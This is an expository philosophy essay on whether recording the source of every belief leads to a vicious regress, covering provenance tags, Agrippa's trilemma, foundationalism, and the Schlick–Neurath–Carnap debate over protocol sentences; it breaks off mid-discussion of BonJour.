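# Recording the Sources of Beliefs: the Regress and the Claims That Carry No Attribution

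## How recording the source of every belief leads to a regress

People get most of their beliefs from others, such as teachers, friends, newspapers and reference books. They often remember the source, and many computer programs record it. A record of where a claim came from and how it was derived is called its provenance. A note about where a belief came from is itself something the note-keeper believes, and it has a source too. Anyone who wants a source for every belief can ask for the source of the note, and then for the source of that answer. A series like this, in which meeting a demand creates a new case of the same demand, is called a regress. Philosophers and designers of reasoning programs disagree about whether this regress ever stops, and about whether it matters if it doesn't.

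### Tags and what they are for

Ana reads in the newspaper that it will rain tomorrow. "It will rain tomorrow" is a first-order claim, which means it is about the world, and it is true if it rains tomorrow. "The newspaper says that it will rain tomorrow" is an attributed claim, and it is true if the newspaper says so, even if tomorrow is dry. Its source tag is "the newspaper says that". If Ana plans her day around the rain, she has moved from the attributed claim to "it will rain". This step is called detachment, and it leaves her with an unattributed claim, which she holds and uses without a source tag. She doesn't have to be certain of the claim. She may give rain a 70% chance and revise that later.

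Tags can also be nested. If the newspaper took its forecast from the weather service, Ana can write, "The newspaper says that the weather service says that it will rain tomorrow." That whole sentence is the outermost claim because no tag encloses it. She can add "Ana remembers reading that" to the front, but then the longer sentence becomes the outermost claim.

The tag lets Ana weigh the source, since a forecast from the weather service deserves more trust than one from the horoscope page. W3C's *Provenance Working Group*, which wrote a standard for exchanging provenance between web applications, similarly says that provenance helps people assess the quality, reliability or trustworthiness of a thing. The tag also lets Ana retract beliefs. If the newspaper admits that it printed last year's weather page by mistake, she can use her tags to find the forecast and the wind warning next to it,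 and withdraw both. Without them she cannot tell which beliefs to give up. The damage from a bad belief also spreads. The psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Consider the Source*, compare it to one wrong entry in a running total, which makes every later total wrong.

Tags also keep "people say that p" separate from p. In a nested example from Cosmides and Tooby, Chagnon was under the impression that Clifford has claimed, among other things, that quantum physicists have demonstrated that science is only a set of arbitrary opinions. Someone deciding how to stop an epidemic should not act on the innermost claim, but the tags let them store it and reason about what else Clifford might think. In Cosmides and Tooby's model of the mind, the inner claims cannot leave the structure on their own, but the whole structure carries no mark that it is true, moves freely, and can combine with anything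 else the person knows. In their view, the mind treats information as true just by letting it move without restriction, and pairing each usable item with a second item marking it as true would be inefficient and cumbersome. An engineer could accept that inefficiency, but the second item, "it is true that p", would then itself carry no mark.

### Two rules for tagging everything

Suppose Ana decides to record a source for everything in her notebook. Her decision could be interpreted as either of two rules. Let B be the set of sentences or beliefs she stores.

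- **Weak rule.** Every b in B has the form "s says that q", for some source s and some claim q.
- **Strong rule.** For every b in B there is a source s such that "s says that b" is also in B.

The weak rule is easy to satisfy. A notebook whose only line is "The newspaper says that it will rain tomorrow" satisfies it, but nothing in the notebook gives a source for that line. Ana can rewrite the line as "Ana remembers reading that the newspaper says that it will rain tomorrow", which also satisfies the rule and also lacks a source. Because the rule governs only the form of each sentence, it keeps bare claims about the weather out of the notebook but leaves the outermost sentence without a source, however many layers she adds.

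The strong rule closes that gap, at a price that depends on how tags refer to what they tag. Take first the case in which a tag contains the tagged sentence whole, as a quotation does. Start with any stored sentence b₀. The strong rule puts b₁, "s₁ says that b₀", in the notebook, then b₂, "s₂ says that b₁", and so on. Each sentence contains the previous one plus at least one more word, so

length(b₀) < length(b₁) < length(b₂) < …

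Each of these sentences is longer than the one it tags, so they are all different and the notebook holds infinitely many. This is true even if Ana runs out of new sources, because "Ana wrote that Ana wrote that it will rain" is a different sentence from "Ana wrote that it will rain". "It will rain tomorrow" is four words and each "Ana wrote that" adds three, so writing out this one forecast and its first thousand tagged versions would take about 1.5 million words.

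Richard Dedekind used nearly the same construction in 1888 to argue that infinitely many things exist. *Dedekind's Proof* (Boucher 2000) sets out the argument. Dedekind considers the set of things that can be objects of his thought, and pairs each thing s in it with the thought that s can be an object of his thought. Different things get different thoughts, and every such thought is in the set. But Dedekind is also in the set, and he is not a thought, so the pairing maps the whole set into only a part of itself, which is impossible for a finite set. Each sentence in the notebook can likewise be paired with its tag. Different sentences get different tags, and the bare forecast "it will rain tomorrow", if Ana stores it, is not a tag.

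Mathematicians no longer accept Dedekind's argument as a proof. The Open Logic Project's *Dedekind's "Proof" of the Existence of an Infinite Set* objects that it concerns psychological objects, and merely possible ones, and that it gives no reason to gather them into a single set. Bolzano, too, had drawn his examples of infinity from what he called the domain of the non-actual, where he counted infinitely many truths and propositions. The difference between possible and actual matters for records because Ana may be able to think, of any line in her notebook, that she wrote it, without having written infinitely many lines. The strong rule is about what someone has actually stored. A rule requiring only that Ana be able to produce a source when asked would not commit her to infinitely many entries.

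The other case is that of tags which refer to records by name. Suppose Ana numbers her lines:

1. It will rain tomorrow.
2. Lines 1 and 3 came from Ana.
3. Line 2 came from Ben.

Every line now has a source on the page, and the page has three lines. Anyone who traces the sources goes from line 1 to line 2, from there to line 3, and back to line 2. The length argument fails because a name can be shorter than the thing it names. Line 2 has to cover two lines at once, though. The forecast is not a tag, so a finite notebook that includes it always has fewer tags than lines, and at least one tag must do double duty. (A line that listed itself among the lines it covers would close the loop in a single step.)

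Working formats use names in this way. *PROV-DM* (Belhajjame, B'Far and colleagues, 2013), the web standard's data model, includes "bundles" to support "provenance of provenance". Commenting on a draft, Miles (2012) proposed defining a bundle as a named set of provenance descriptions that is itself an entity, which allows further descriptions of it.

The contrast between quoting and naming illustrates a general point about regresses. Gratton (1997), in *What is an Infinite Regress Argument?*, considers the claim that every teacher learned to teach from a distinct teacher. A handful of people could satisfy this claim by teaching one another. The series must continue without end only if every teacher is taught by a *new* teacher. Black (1988), in *Infinite Regresses of Justification*, states the requirement formally. An infinite series of different things follows if something has a certain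 property, if each thing with the property stands in some relation R to another thing with it, and if R is irreflexive (nothing bears it to itself) and transitive (if a bears it to b, and b to c, then a bears it to c). Quoted tags cannot circle back because "is a proper part of" is both irreflexive and transitive, whereas "is named by" is neither.

If we trace the source of any stored claim, then the source of that record, and so on, there are only three possibilities. The chain ends at a claim with no tag, loops back to an earlier record, or continues forever without repeating. Quotation rules out the loop, so the chain must either end at an untagged claim or be endless.

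### Agrippa's trilemma

The three outcomes match an ancient argument about proof. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus sets out five "modes", or patterns of argument, for leading someone to suspend judgement. He was a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*. Sienkiewicz's *Five Modes of Scepticism* notes that another ancient author, Diogenes Laertius, credits the modes to Agrippa, and three of them make up what is now called Agrippa's trilemma. Anyone who offers a proof can be asked to prove that too. If every proof needs a further proof, the argument has no starting point. If the proof relies on the matter in dispute, it is circular, and neither claim can establish the other. If the speaker assumes something without proof, that is the mode of hypothesis.

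Sextus criticizes assumption especially harshly. He argues that an opponent who assumes the opposite is no less worthy of belief. If the assumption is true, the speaker makes it suspect by assuming it instead of proving it, and if it is false, the argument rests on a falsehood. And if assuming something is an acceptable way to prove it, the speaker might as well assume the conclusion.

An unattributed claim in a record need not be the equivalent of a bare assumption in Sextus's argument, because Sextus asks for reasons and a source tag need not be a reason. If Ana writes "the horoscope page says that it will rain", the tag may be accurate and still give her no reason to expect rain. A belief can also be justified without a recorded source. Black describes a man who believes that he seems to see something white because he is having that visual experience. On Black's account, the experience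 justifies the belief, although it isn't itself a belief and nobody has to write it down. A person can also have excellent evidence for something and have forgotten where she got it.

Loops show the difference most clearly. Two claims whose only support is each other have no independent support, which is Sextus's complaint. But two records can each give the other's source and both may be true, because they are reports of history, not proofs. In *Why Pragmatism Cannot Save Us*, Willis defends a minimal standard on which nobody should accept a "bald" assertion, one with no reason behind it. Ana's notebook could follow the strong rule exactly and still consist entirely of bald assertions.

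The two regresses overlap when someone asks why a source deserves trust, because the answer is another claim with its own source. This version of the regress concerns estimates of reliability. Otherwise, solving one regress does not automatically solve the other. The standard positions on reasons are still useful models. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs have justification that does not come from other justified beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another or gain support from the system they belong to, and infinitists hold that the chain of reasons has no end. In terms of Black's schema, foundationalists deny that every justified belief rests on another justified belief, and coherentists deny that the relation of being a reason is both irreflexive and transitive. Black himself takes the foundationalist position, on the basis of experiences such as seeming to see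 white.

### Vicious and harmless regresses

An infinite regress can be harmless. On Gratton's account, a regress is vicious only when it entails an unacceptable result, meaning a false statement or one that conflicts with something people are unwilling to give up. For example, if S is true, then it is true that S is true, and so on without end, but no one considers this a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two series with the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many natural numbers, as expected. If every event had an earlier event as its cause, there would be infinitely many past events, and there is physical evidence against that.

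By this test, the strong rule with quoted tags leads to a vicious regress for any notebook, brain or computer, because each is finite. If a system must also store the tag before it stores the claim, it can never store anything. Gilbert Ryle raised this kind of objection to the theory that every intelligent act needs a prior intelligent act of planning. On Gratton's reconstruction, the theory implies that nobody could act intelligently, since infinitely many acts would have to come first.

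Whether the regress is vicious also depends on what the tags are for. If the purpose is to have no unattributed claims, each quoted tag recreates the problem it was meant to solve, and Gratton counts regresses of this sort as vicious. If the purpose is to know where the forecast came from, the first tag already achieves it. The deeper disagreement is over whether one tag works only if the next one does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Anne gets a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the chain never ends, nobody ever supplied the sugar. Philosophers call an explanation transmissive when each item must first get what it provides from the next. The infinitist Peter Klein denies that reasons work this way. He holds that one belief may be a reason for another simply because it makes the other probable enough. There must be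 a further reason behind it, but that is not what makes it a reason. Similarly, "The newspaper says that" seems to help Ana discount the forecast whether or not she has recorded how she came by those words. If all she wants is a complete record, though, each tag achieves that only if the next one does.

Four views divide over these points:

- The first holds that the chain must end in claims held without attribution, even if they are only claims about what some source said.
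- On the second, every record names its source and none is final, so that anyone may reopen any of them.
- The third accepts that the chain is endless and finds no harm in it, because each attribution can do its work without waiting for the next.
- The fourth holds that a sound belief needs no record of its source, since its soundness depends on how it arose and not on whether anyone kept track.

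## The view that the chain must end in claims held without attribution

The classic defence of an end point, in Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, is about proof. Aristotle was answering two groups who agreed that people can know something only by demonstrating it, which means deriving it from premises they already know. One group concluded that nobody knows anything, because the series of demonstrations either never ends, so nobody can get through it, or stops at premises that people merely suppose. The other group thought that people could demonstrate everything, because demonstrations could run in a circle.

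Aristotle rejects the assumption that the two groups share. He argues that to know a conclusion by demonstration, a person must know its premises, and since those premises cannot rest on further premises forever, the series ends in premises that people know without demonstrating them. The series cannot circle back instead, because a premise must be prior to its conclusion and better known, and nothing can be both prior and posterior to the same thing. He also objects that a circular proof shows only that if A is true, then A is true. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. In a circle, C is just A again, so the proof establishes only "if A, then A", and anyone could prove anything that way.

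The doubters could accept all of this and still deny that anyone knows anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that a regress argument shows at most that if any beliefs are justified, some are justified without resting on others. To conclude that there are such beliefs, one must add that justification is possible, which only the most radical sceptics refuse to grant.

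Near the end of the work, Aristotle traces first premises, which nobody has demonstrated, back to perception. Some animals retain what they perceive as memories. Many memories of the same thing make up an experience, and from experience a person comes to grasp something general. He compares the process to a rout in battle, which stops when one soldier makes a stand and then another does. Someone who holds a first premise could therefore describe how she learned it, but she did not derive the premise from that description.

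### From proofs to sources

Modern foundationalists apply the argument to support of every kind. Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, presents it as a process of elimination. He starts with the outcomes of Agrippa's trilemma but splits one of them in two, because a chain that stops may stop at an unjustified belief or at a belief justified without help from others. Hasan calls the idea that an unjustified belief could justify other beliefs "garbage foundationalism". On that theory, someone over six feet tall could justify the belief that aliens had abducted him just by believing, for no reason, that aliens had abducted everyone over six feet tall.

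Beliefs that come from sources seem to need two kinds of support. Ana expects rain because the newspaper forecasts it. She needs a reason to think that the newspaper printed that forecast, and arguably also a reason to think that its forecasts tend to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia states this as a general principle about inference, but adds that many philosophers, including some foundationalists, reject the second requirement. If Ana must infer both of these beliefs, each of them needs two more, and so on. Unless some beliefs repeat, the tenth round alone requires 1,024 of them. The foundationalist proposes that some beliefs of both kinds are justified without inference.

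An argument by elimination is only as strong as its reasons for rejecting the alternatives, so James Pryor prefers to argue from examples. When he has a headache, he is justified in believing that he has one, and it is hard to think of any other proposition that his justification depends on. This example supports the claim that some end points exist, but it doesn't show that every other justified belief depends on them.

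### Schlick's affirmations

If headaches are a good example, present experience is a natural place to look for end points. Moritz Schlick, the central figure of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, looked for them there. Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, joined a dispute about "protocol statements", the records of observation that science was supposed to start from. A typical one says that N. N. observed something at a certain time and place. N. N. may have lied or made a slip, the printer may have made an error, and even a person's own report from two minutes ago may turn out to describe a hallucination. Schlick concluded that a protocol statement is a hypothesis like every other statement in science. Otto Neurath, another member of the Circle, accepted this, but Schlick objected that if truth only required statements to agree with one another, a consistent fairy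 tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook.

He thought one class of statements, which he called *Konstatierungen*, escaped this doubt. His translator calls them "confirmations", while Hung (1985), in *Remarks on affirmations (konstatierungen)*, uses "affirmations". These statements have the form "Here now so and so", as in "Here yellow borders on blue" or "Here now pain".

A person can understand most statements about the world without knowing whether they are true. Ana understands "There is a heron on the roof" before she looks. "This here", however, gets its meaning from an act of pointing. Nobody can understand "Here now blue" without attending to what it is about, and attending to it also shows that it is true. Understanding an affirmation and verifying it are therefore a single act. Schlick compares affirmations with analytic statements, which are true by definition. Understanding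 either kind is enough to know that it is true, but of the two, only affirmations convey anything about the world.

Suppose Schlick writes "Here now blue" on a slip of paper. When someone reads it at another desk the next day, "here" and "now" no longer pick out what he saw. He can repair the sentence by adding a name, a date and a place, to give "M. S. perceived blue" on a certain day in April 1934, at a certain spot. But people can understand that sentence without seeing anything blue, so understanding it is no longer a way of checking it, and it might be false. Schlick says the repaired sentence is equivalent to the statement that M. S. made the affirmation "here now blue" at that time and place, so it is an attributed claim. The affirmation mentioned no observer and carried no source tag, but writing it down in a usable form adds a tag. Remembering it doesn't avoid the problem, because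 Schlick treats a memory trace as a hypothesis too.

Affirmations thus remain certain, but they are over before anyone can draw a conclusion from them. Schlick accepts this and moves them from the beginning of inquiry to the end, so on his view science leads to them but does not rest on them. For example, an astronomer predicts that a star will line up with the cross wires of a telescope at a certain moment, looks, and sees it there. The affirmation settles the prediction and brings a feeling of fulfilment.

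This is a serious problem for anyone who wanted an end point for a record. A minute later the astronomer has only a memory or a note that the test succeeded, and on Schlick's own account that is a hypothesis, so no line in a notebook can be an affirmation. A notebook will have untagged lines, but they cannot have the certainty of the moments that prompted them. According to *Hidden Agendas*, Schlick's colleagues had already given up on absolutely certain foundations, and they objected instead to his assumption that one can compare statements with facts.

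The certainty may also cover less than Schlick supposed. "Blue" puts an experience into a general category, and people can categorize wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who correctly believes she is seeing a certain shade, but is so bad at telling shades apart that her belief is little more than a lucky guess. Schlick could reply that she has not understood her own statement, but then she may be unable to tell whether she has made an affirmation at all. The philosopher McGrew falls back on the belief "I am experiencing this", which nobody can hold falsely. Critics usually object that this belief conveys nothing about what the experience is like, so it is hard to see what other beliefs it could support.

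### Sellars on what an observer has to know

Wilfrid Sellars thought that the trouble lay deeper. Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), attacks what he calls the Myth of the Given. One form of the myth is that there are facts which people know without inferring them and without needing to know anything else, and that these facts are the final court of appeal for all other claims. Sellars agrees that people know some things without inferring them. What he denies is that they could know those things while knowing nothing else. His argument concerns the report "This is green":

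1. A report expresses knowledge, and not just conviction, only if it has authority, which means that it deserves to be believed.
2. Other statements cannot supply all of this authority, because the speaker would then be inferring that the thing is green, not observing it.
3. An inner awareness that guarantees itself cannot supply it either. To notice that something is green, a person must already have the concept of green, and people acquire that concept through long training with public objects.
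4. That leaves reliability. The speaker has acquired a tendency to say "This is green" when she looks at green things in normal conditions, so anyone who hears her can infer that something green is there.
5. A reliable tendency is not enough, or the reading on a thermometer would count as knowledge. The speaker must also recognize the authority of her own report.
6. To do that, she has to know that when people say "This is green" in those conditions, it is a reliable sign that something green is present.

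The supposed end point therefore depends on a general belief about a source, the speaker herself. When Ana looks at a leaf and says "This is green", her claim carries no attribution and she hasn't inferred it from anything. Yet on Sellars's account, it expresses knowledge only because she also knows that her saying so in daylight is a good sign that something is green.

This seems to start a new regress. Ana presumably learned from past cases that her colour reports are reliable. If she knew about those cases by observation, she must already have known that her reports were reliable, which requires still earlier cases, and so on back through her childhood. Sellars answers that Ana must know now that her reports are reliable, but need not have known it at the time of those past cases. As a small child, she said "green" in front of grass because adults had trained her to, and she knew nothing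 about reliability. Now that she has the concepts, she can remember that the grass was green when she said so, and she can cite this as evidence. The regress stops at trained responses that were not yet knowledge. This answer rests on Sellars's argument that to say Ana knows something is to place her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe an event inside her.

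The answer removes the regress into the past. But Ana's trust in her colour reports still rests on remembered cases, and she can hardly rely on her memories of colours unless she believes she was good at identifying them. Sellars does not deny this mutual dependence. He says that general beliefs rest on observation reports in one logical dimension and that the reports rest on general beliefs in another, a remark that Koons (2017) calls well known but not well understood. Sellars thinks knowledge is rational because people can correct it and can put any claim in doubt, "though not all at once".

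Laurence BonJour turned Sellars's objection into a dilemma in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (1978) and in later work. If Ana's awareness of the leaf involves accepting or classifying something, it could support her belief, but it needs justification as much as the belief did. If it doesn't, it needs no justification, but it is hard to see how it could supply any. Foundationalists have answered that Ana may be directly aware of the fact, her thought about it, and the match between them, all at once. None of these is a further belief, and it is unclear what else she would need for her belief to be justified.

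BonJour also argued that a believer must have reason to think that her belief has whatever feature makes it basic, and that beliefs with that feature are likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this requirement also undermines BonJour's alternative. He thought at the time that beliefs are justified by fitting together, but then Ana would need a prior reason to think that her beliefs do fit together and that such beliefs tend to be true. BonJour later became a foundationalist. Sellars faces a similar problem. If Ana must recognize the authority of her colour reports, Sellars needs a reason why she need not also recognize the authority of her belief that they are reliable.

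### End points that can be wrong

Modest foundationalists ask much less of an end point than Schlick did. Most foundationalists now hold that a belief can be justified without help from other beliefs and still be false. For example, someone might mistake an itch for a mild pain. Michael Huemer and Pryor extend this view to ordinary perception. If the leaf looks green to Ana, she is justified in believing that it is green, unless she has reason to think otherwise. If she then learns that the lamp above it is green, she should give up that belief. This doesn't mean she had been relying on a belief about the lamp, which she may never have noticed.

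In other versions, the chain ends in something that the believer does not represent at all. For example, a belief could be basic because a reliable faculty produced it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* explains. Ana's eyes then have to be reliable, but she need not have any belief about whether they are. This view denies the claim that a speaker must recognize her own authority, on which Sellars's argument depends. Its defenders can say that Sellars describes what Ana needs to be justified in believing *that she is justified*. William Alston emphasizes that this is on a different level from being justified in believing that the leaf is green.

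The danger is that end points become too easy to get. If a table looks red to Ana and that justifies her belief that it is red, she can infer that it is not a white table under a red light. She then seems to have ruled out the red light without checking the lighting, and Hasan reports that some philosophers find this very implausible. If justification requires a reliable faculty, someone given exactly Ana's experiences by an evil demon would have unjustified beliefs about the world while Ana's were justified, though neither could tell which of them she was. Many who favour the requirement accept this.

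Sellars's requirement is more plausible for defending a belief than for being justified in holding it. If Ana has to vouch for the colour of a leaf to someone who doubts her, she should be able to say why her word can be trusted. But a three-year-old who sees a green leaf has presumably learned something about it, even though she has no views on how reliable her own reports are. So the modest account seems closer to the truth about justification.

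### Having no tag and needing no support

Sellars and the modest foundationalists can agree that some beliefs carry no attribution. They disagree about whether any belief needs no support from other beliefs. Carrying no attribution and needing no support are different properties, and a belief can have either without the other.

Suppose Ana picked up a rumour that the bridge is closed and has forgotten who told her. Her belief has no tag, but it needs support as much as any other belief does. Sellars's observation report also has no tag and depends on other knowledge. He explicitly warns against assuming that knowledge which isn't inferred presupposes no other knowledge. A claim can also have a tag without needing support from other beliefs. Ana can write in her notebook, "Ana noticed at nine o'clock that she had a headache." The line records where the claim came from, but at nine o'clock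 she didn't need the line, or any other belief, to be justified in thinking that her head hurt.

"Needs no support" is ambiguous. Hasan separates three things philosophers may mean when they call a belief foundational: its justification doesn't depend on any other belief, it doesn't depend on other beliefs being *justified*, or it doesn't depend on an inference from other beliefs. On some views, the justification for Ana's belief that she believes it will rain depends on her actually having the belief about rain, but not on that belief being justified. Similarly, Ana can have excellent grounds for "The newspaper says that it will rain" when the newspaper has none for its forecast. Memory may work differently, because on some accounts what Ana remembers about the leaf is justified only if her original perception was, even though she doesn't infer the one from the other.

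The two theses also need different arguments. The length argument about quoted tags shows that a finite notebook has an untagged line, whether or not Ana made that line up. Aristotle's argument is about what people must know to demonstrate anything, and it would be just as strong if every first premise came with a full account of who learned it, when, and from what.

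## The view that every record names its source and none is final

Otto Neurath wanted scientific evidence to include an account of who observed what and when, and he denied that science has any first premises. *Protocol Sentences* (Neurath 1932) divides the factual sentences of science into protocol sentences, which record observations and name the observer, and all others, such as laws. He compares scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never take it into dry dock and start again with the best materials. They can replace any plank, but they must rely on the rest of the ship while they do it.

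### Otto and the table

Neurath's example of a complete protocol has three layers, one inside another:

- Otto makes a protocol at 3:17.
- The protocol reports that Otto said something to himself at 3:16.
- What he said to himself was that "at 3:15 o'clock there was a table in the room perceived by Otto".

The innermost layer is about the room and about Otto, and it is false if there was no table or if he was looking the other way. The middle layer is about what Otto put into words in his head, which he could have done even if there was no table. The outermost layer is about what he recorded. Neurath calls only the whole sentence a protocol sentence, though the parts in brackets are also factual sentences.

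Neurath uses the middle layer, which records what the person thought, to deal with lies, dreams and hallucinations. In one example, Otto says to himself that there is nothing in the room but a bird, and then, to amuse himself, writes that there is nothing in it but a table. A reader who finds this out can keep the claim that Otto wrote those words and drop the claim that he thought them. If Otto hallucinated the table, the reader can keep both of those claims and drop only the claim that there was a table. Someone who had stored only "There was a table in the room" would have to drop the whole record in either case.

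The innermost layer still combines the table with Otto's perception of it. Neurath later separated the two, as Joseph Bentley explains in *Ways of the Scientific World-Conception* (edited by Damböck, Friedl and Höfer, 2024). In the later version, Karl's protocol reports that Karl formulates that Karl is seeing that there is a round table in the room. If Karl writes this as a joke without seeing a table, but there happens to be one behind the door, a reader can accept the outermost and innermost layers and reject the two between them. In 1941 Neurath drew up charts that sort protocols by which of the four layers someone accepts.

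### A name in place of "I"

Neurath did not count "Now joy" or "Now red circle" as a complete protocol. Even to fill the innermost brackets of one, they would have to become "Otto now joy" and "Otto now sees a red circle". Schlick's affirmations named no one, and they lost their certainty as soon as anyone wrote them down in a usable form. Neurath never sought that certainty, and wanted sentences that could be used later, and by other people as well.

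To show why a record must name its source, Neurath imagines a man who has lost his memory and sight and learns to read again with a special apparatus. The notes this man once took are now as foreign to him as anyone else's. Neurath thinks everyone is in a similar position. When Robinson Crusoe reads what he wrote yesterday, he is related to its author just as he is related to Friday. Unlike "I", which refers to whoever uses it, "Crusoe" refers to the same man for every reader.

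Neurath therefore gives his own protocols no special status. He can distinguish an Otto-protocol from a Karl-protocol, but he thinks science has no use for the category "mine". He may well discard one of his own protocols and adopt a colleague's instead. People hold on to their own protocols more stubbornly than to those of others, but he calls this a historical accident.

Crusoe may have an advantage with his own notes, however. Gergely Ambrus, in the collection by Damböck and colleagues, points out that the comparison with Friday fails if people can reliably recognize a present experience as the same kind as an earlier one. Crusoe could then check yesterday's note about the taste of a fruit by eating another, but he could not check Friday's note this way. Crusoe's memory of the taste can still be wrong, though, and to use it as evidence next month, he will have to write it down with a name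 and a date.

### Discarding a protocol

Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle, had held that protocol sentences need no verification. Neurath answers with the case of Kalon, an imaginary scholar who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand, Kalon writes a protocol reporting that he said to himself that there was nothing in the room except a table. With his right hand, he writes the same protocol with a bird in place of the table. Neurath says science cannot use both, even if nobody can tell which to exclude, or whether to exclude both. And if one protocol can conflict with another, it can also conflict with a large body of laws and other protocols, though perhaps only a long argument would uncover the conflict. On Carnap's view, scientists might then have to change their laws but never the protocol. Neurath allows them to drop the protocol, because he thinks nothing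 counts as a sentence unless people can discard it.

Kalon's two protocols don't strictly contradict each other, because he did write both, and a confused man might have said both things to himself. Only the innermost layers conflict, and only when someone removes their tags and compares them. Neurath must therefore mean that accepting a protocol normally involves accepting what is inside the brackets, until there is a reason to drop a layer. People usually treat sources this way, but it means a science made of nested protocols still contains claims about tables and birds that people use without their tags.

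Neurath pictures the testing of protocols as a sorting machine. Laws and other factual sentences, including earlier protocols, make its gears mesh. If a new protocol leads to a contradiction, a bell rings, and scientists must either replace that protocol with another or rebuild the machine. Neurath adds that it doesn't matter who rebuilds it or whose protocols go in.

### Who vouches for the outermost layer

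Suppose someone asks how we know that Otto made his protocol at 3:17. Neurath could enclose it in a protocol of his own, made at 3:20, which reports that he saw Otto's. He accepts something like this even for his own notes, since he says that Neurath must describe how Neurath's protocol looks to him, just as he would describe Kalon's. But then no tag encloses the 3:20 protocol. Beginning Otto's protocol with his name doesn't solve the problem, because the name works like a signature, and a reader still has to accept that the signature is his.

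Neurath would say that the outermost layer needs no one to vouch for it. Scientists accept it because it fits with the other sentences they accept, and they may later discard it. Laws are an even clearer case. "Iron expands when heated" names no observer and no time, and Neurath doesn't require it to. A science built to his plan therefore contains many unattributed claims, all open to revision, and so breaks even the weak rule that every stored sentence has the form "s says that q".

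Modest foundationalists can agree with all of this, but they think an end point can have some support before anyone compares it with other beliefs. Neurath tests a sentence only by whether it fits with the sentences already accepted.

### Carnap's reply

Carnap replied later in 1932 in *On Protocol Sentences*. He argued that he and Neurath were proposing two legitimate ways to construct the language of science, not defending incompatible views about evidence. Protocols could be sentences outside that language, with rules for translating them into it, or sentences within it, as Neurath wanted. Carnap now said that "it is a matter of decision" which sentences people use as protocols at a given time, and that any concrete sentence of the physical language could serve as one. He also adopted Karl Popper's idea that testing never reaches a last sentence.

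Carnap still objected to the brackets. According to Bentley, he thought that three nested components were impractical, and that a sentence referring to another by containing it was a defect of syntax. (A sentence can instead refer to another by name, which allows records to form loops.) Bertrand Russell made a deeper objection in 1941. He argued that if Neurath is right, all empirical knowledge rests on people's recollections of words they used earlier, and that Neurath gives no reason for preferring recollections to perceptions. Carnap told Neurath in 1943 that he agreed with Russell about the triple structure, though he shared the conception of evidence behind it.

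Bentley thinks that Russell misread the brackets as marking the clauses of an ordinary sentence. On his interpretation, they set out when, where and how someone made an observation, so that other people can decide whether to accept the report. A protocol would then be something like a form with boxes to fill in. This answers Russell, because recording when Otto spoke to himself doesn't make his inner speech the reason for believing in the table. But the form then only helps people decide, and a scientist who accepts the report ends up believing that there was a table in the room, a belief that doesn't record its source.

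Carnap was right that people can choose how to write their records, but they can't use the format to decide which of Kalon's two protocols to believe, since both have the same format. Carnap soon retreated from the idea that any concrete sentence could serve as a protocol. By 1936 he was recommending protocols about ordinary, medium-sized things, in terms that people can check with a few observations.

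### The fairy tale

Schlick thought Neurath had lost the connection between science and the world. Schlick's fairy tale describes a grotesque place on a distant star, where nobody can make an observation that contradicts it. If truth is only agreement among sentences, the tale is true. He says he could even set it on Earth and demand that everyone else adjust their statements to fit it. More generally, there are many ways to remove the contradictions from a set of statements, and the resulting consistent systems will contradict one another.

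One way to choose between systems would be to keep the statements that can be kept with the fewest changes elsewhere. Schlick objects that this rule needs a collection of statements to work on. If the collection includes everything anyone has ever asserted, jokes and lies count as much as measurements. To exclude them, people have to ask where each statement came from, and Schlick thinks that in answering they have already judged how far to trust it. He concludes that, apart from very special cases, whether a statement is open to correction depends only on its origin.

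This makes the source of a statement even more important than Neurath had made it, but Schlick also ranks his own observations above every other source. He imagines that all books and teachers agree with one another but contradict much of what he observes. Neurath's method seems to require him to give up his own observations. Schlick says he would sooner exclaim, "What I see, I see!" and regard everyone else as "dreaming fools".

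Neurath's paper contains the beginnings of a reply to Schlick. Neurath required an acceptable set of sentences to include protocols as well as be consistent, and a story about an unobservable star has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* notes that he called data statements "control statements" and thought metaphysical claims could be recognized because they were isolated and uncontrolled. Schlick could write protocols into his tale, each with an observer's name and a time. Neurath can respond that nobody made those protocols, and that his machine sorts only protocols that people really throw into it.

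That seems correct, but it relies on something besides agreement among sentences. "Nobody made that protocol" is another sentence, and the storyteller can add its denial to the tale. Otto's protocol differs from the invented ones because a man in a room wrote it, and his writing it was an event. Schlick would say that "Otto wrote this" agrees with reality. Neurath avoided the notions of truth and correspondence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia he denounced Schlick's talk of reality. He could instead say that scientists have learned to write certain things when they are near tables, and to accept some of what others write. At some point, then, somebody accepts a protocol without first recording that she accepts it.

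Neurath's account also fits ordinary disagreements better than Schlick's. An astronomer whose reading conflicts with those of all her colleagues will usually check her telescope before deciding that they are dreaming.

### BonJour's doxastic presumption

BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) avoids part of the fairy-tale objection because his theory is about justification. Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* that BonJour thought a belief is true if it corresponds to the facts, and justified if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Besides being consistent, the beliefs in a coherent system should make one another probable and have many inferential links, and a system is less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts. Ana would make her beliefs less coherent by adding Schlick's tale, which has nothing to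 do with the rest of them. But a better storyteller might link the tale to her other beliefs. BonJour lists as standard objections that there could be several coherent systems, and that a coherent system could have no contact with the world.

The doxastic presumption ("doxastic" means "concerning belief") answers a different problem:

1. Ana's belief that it will rain is justified only if it coheres with her whole system of beliefs.
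2. Whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, so that it gives her a reason to hold it.
3. So Ana must have access to the fact that her belief coheres with the rest.
4. For that, she needs a grasp of what the rest of her beliefs are.

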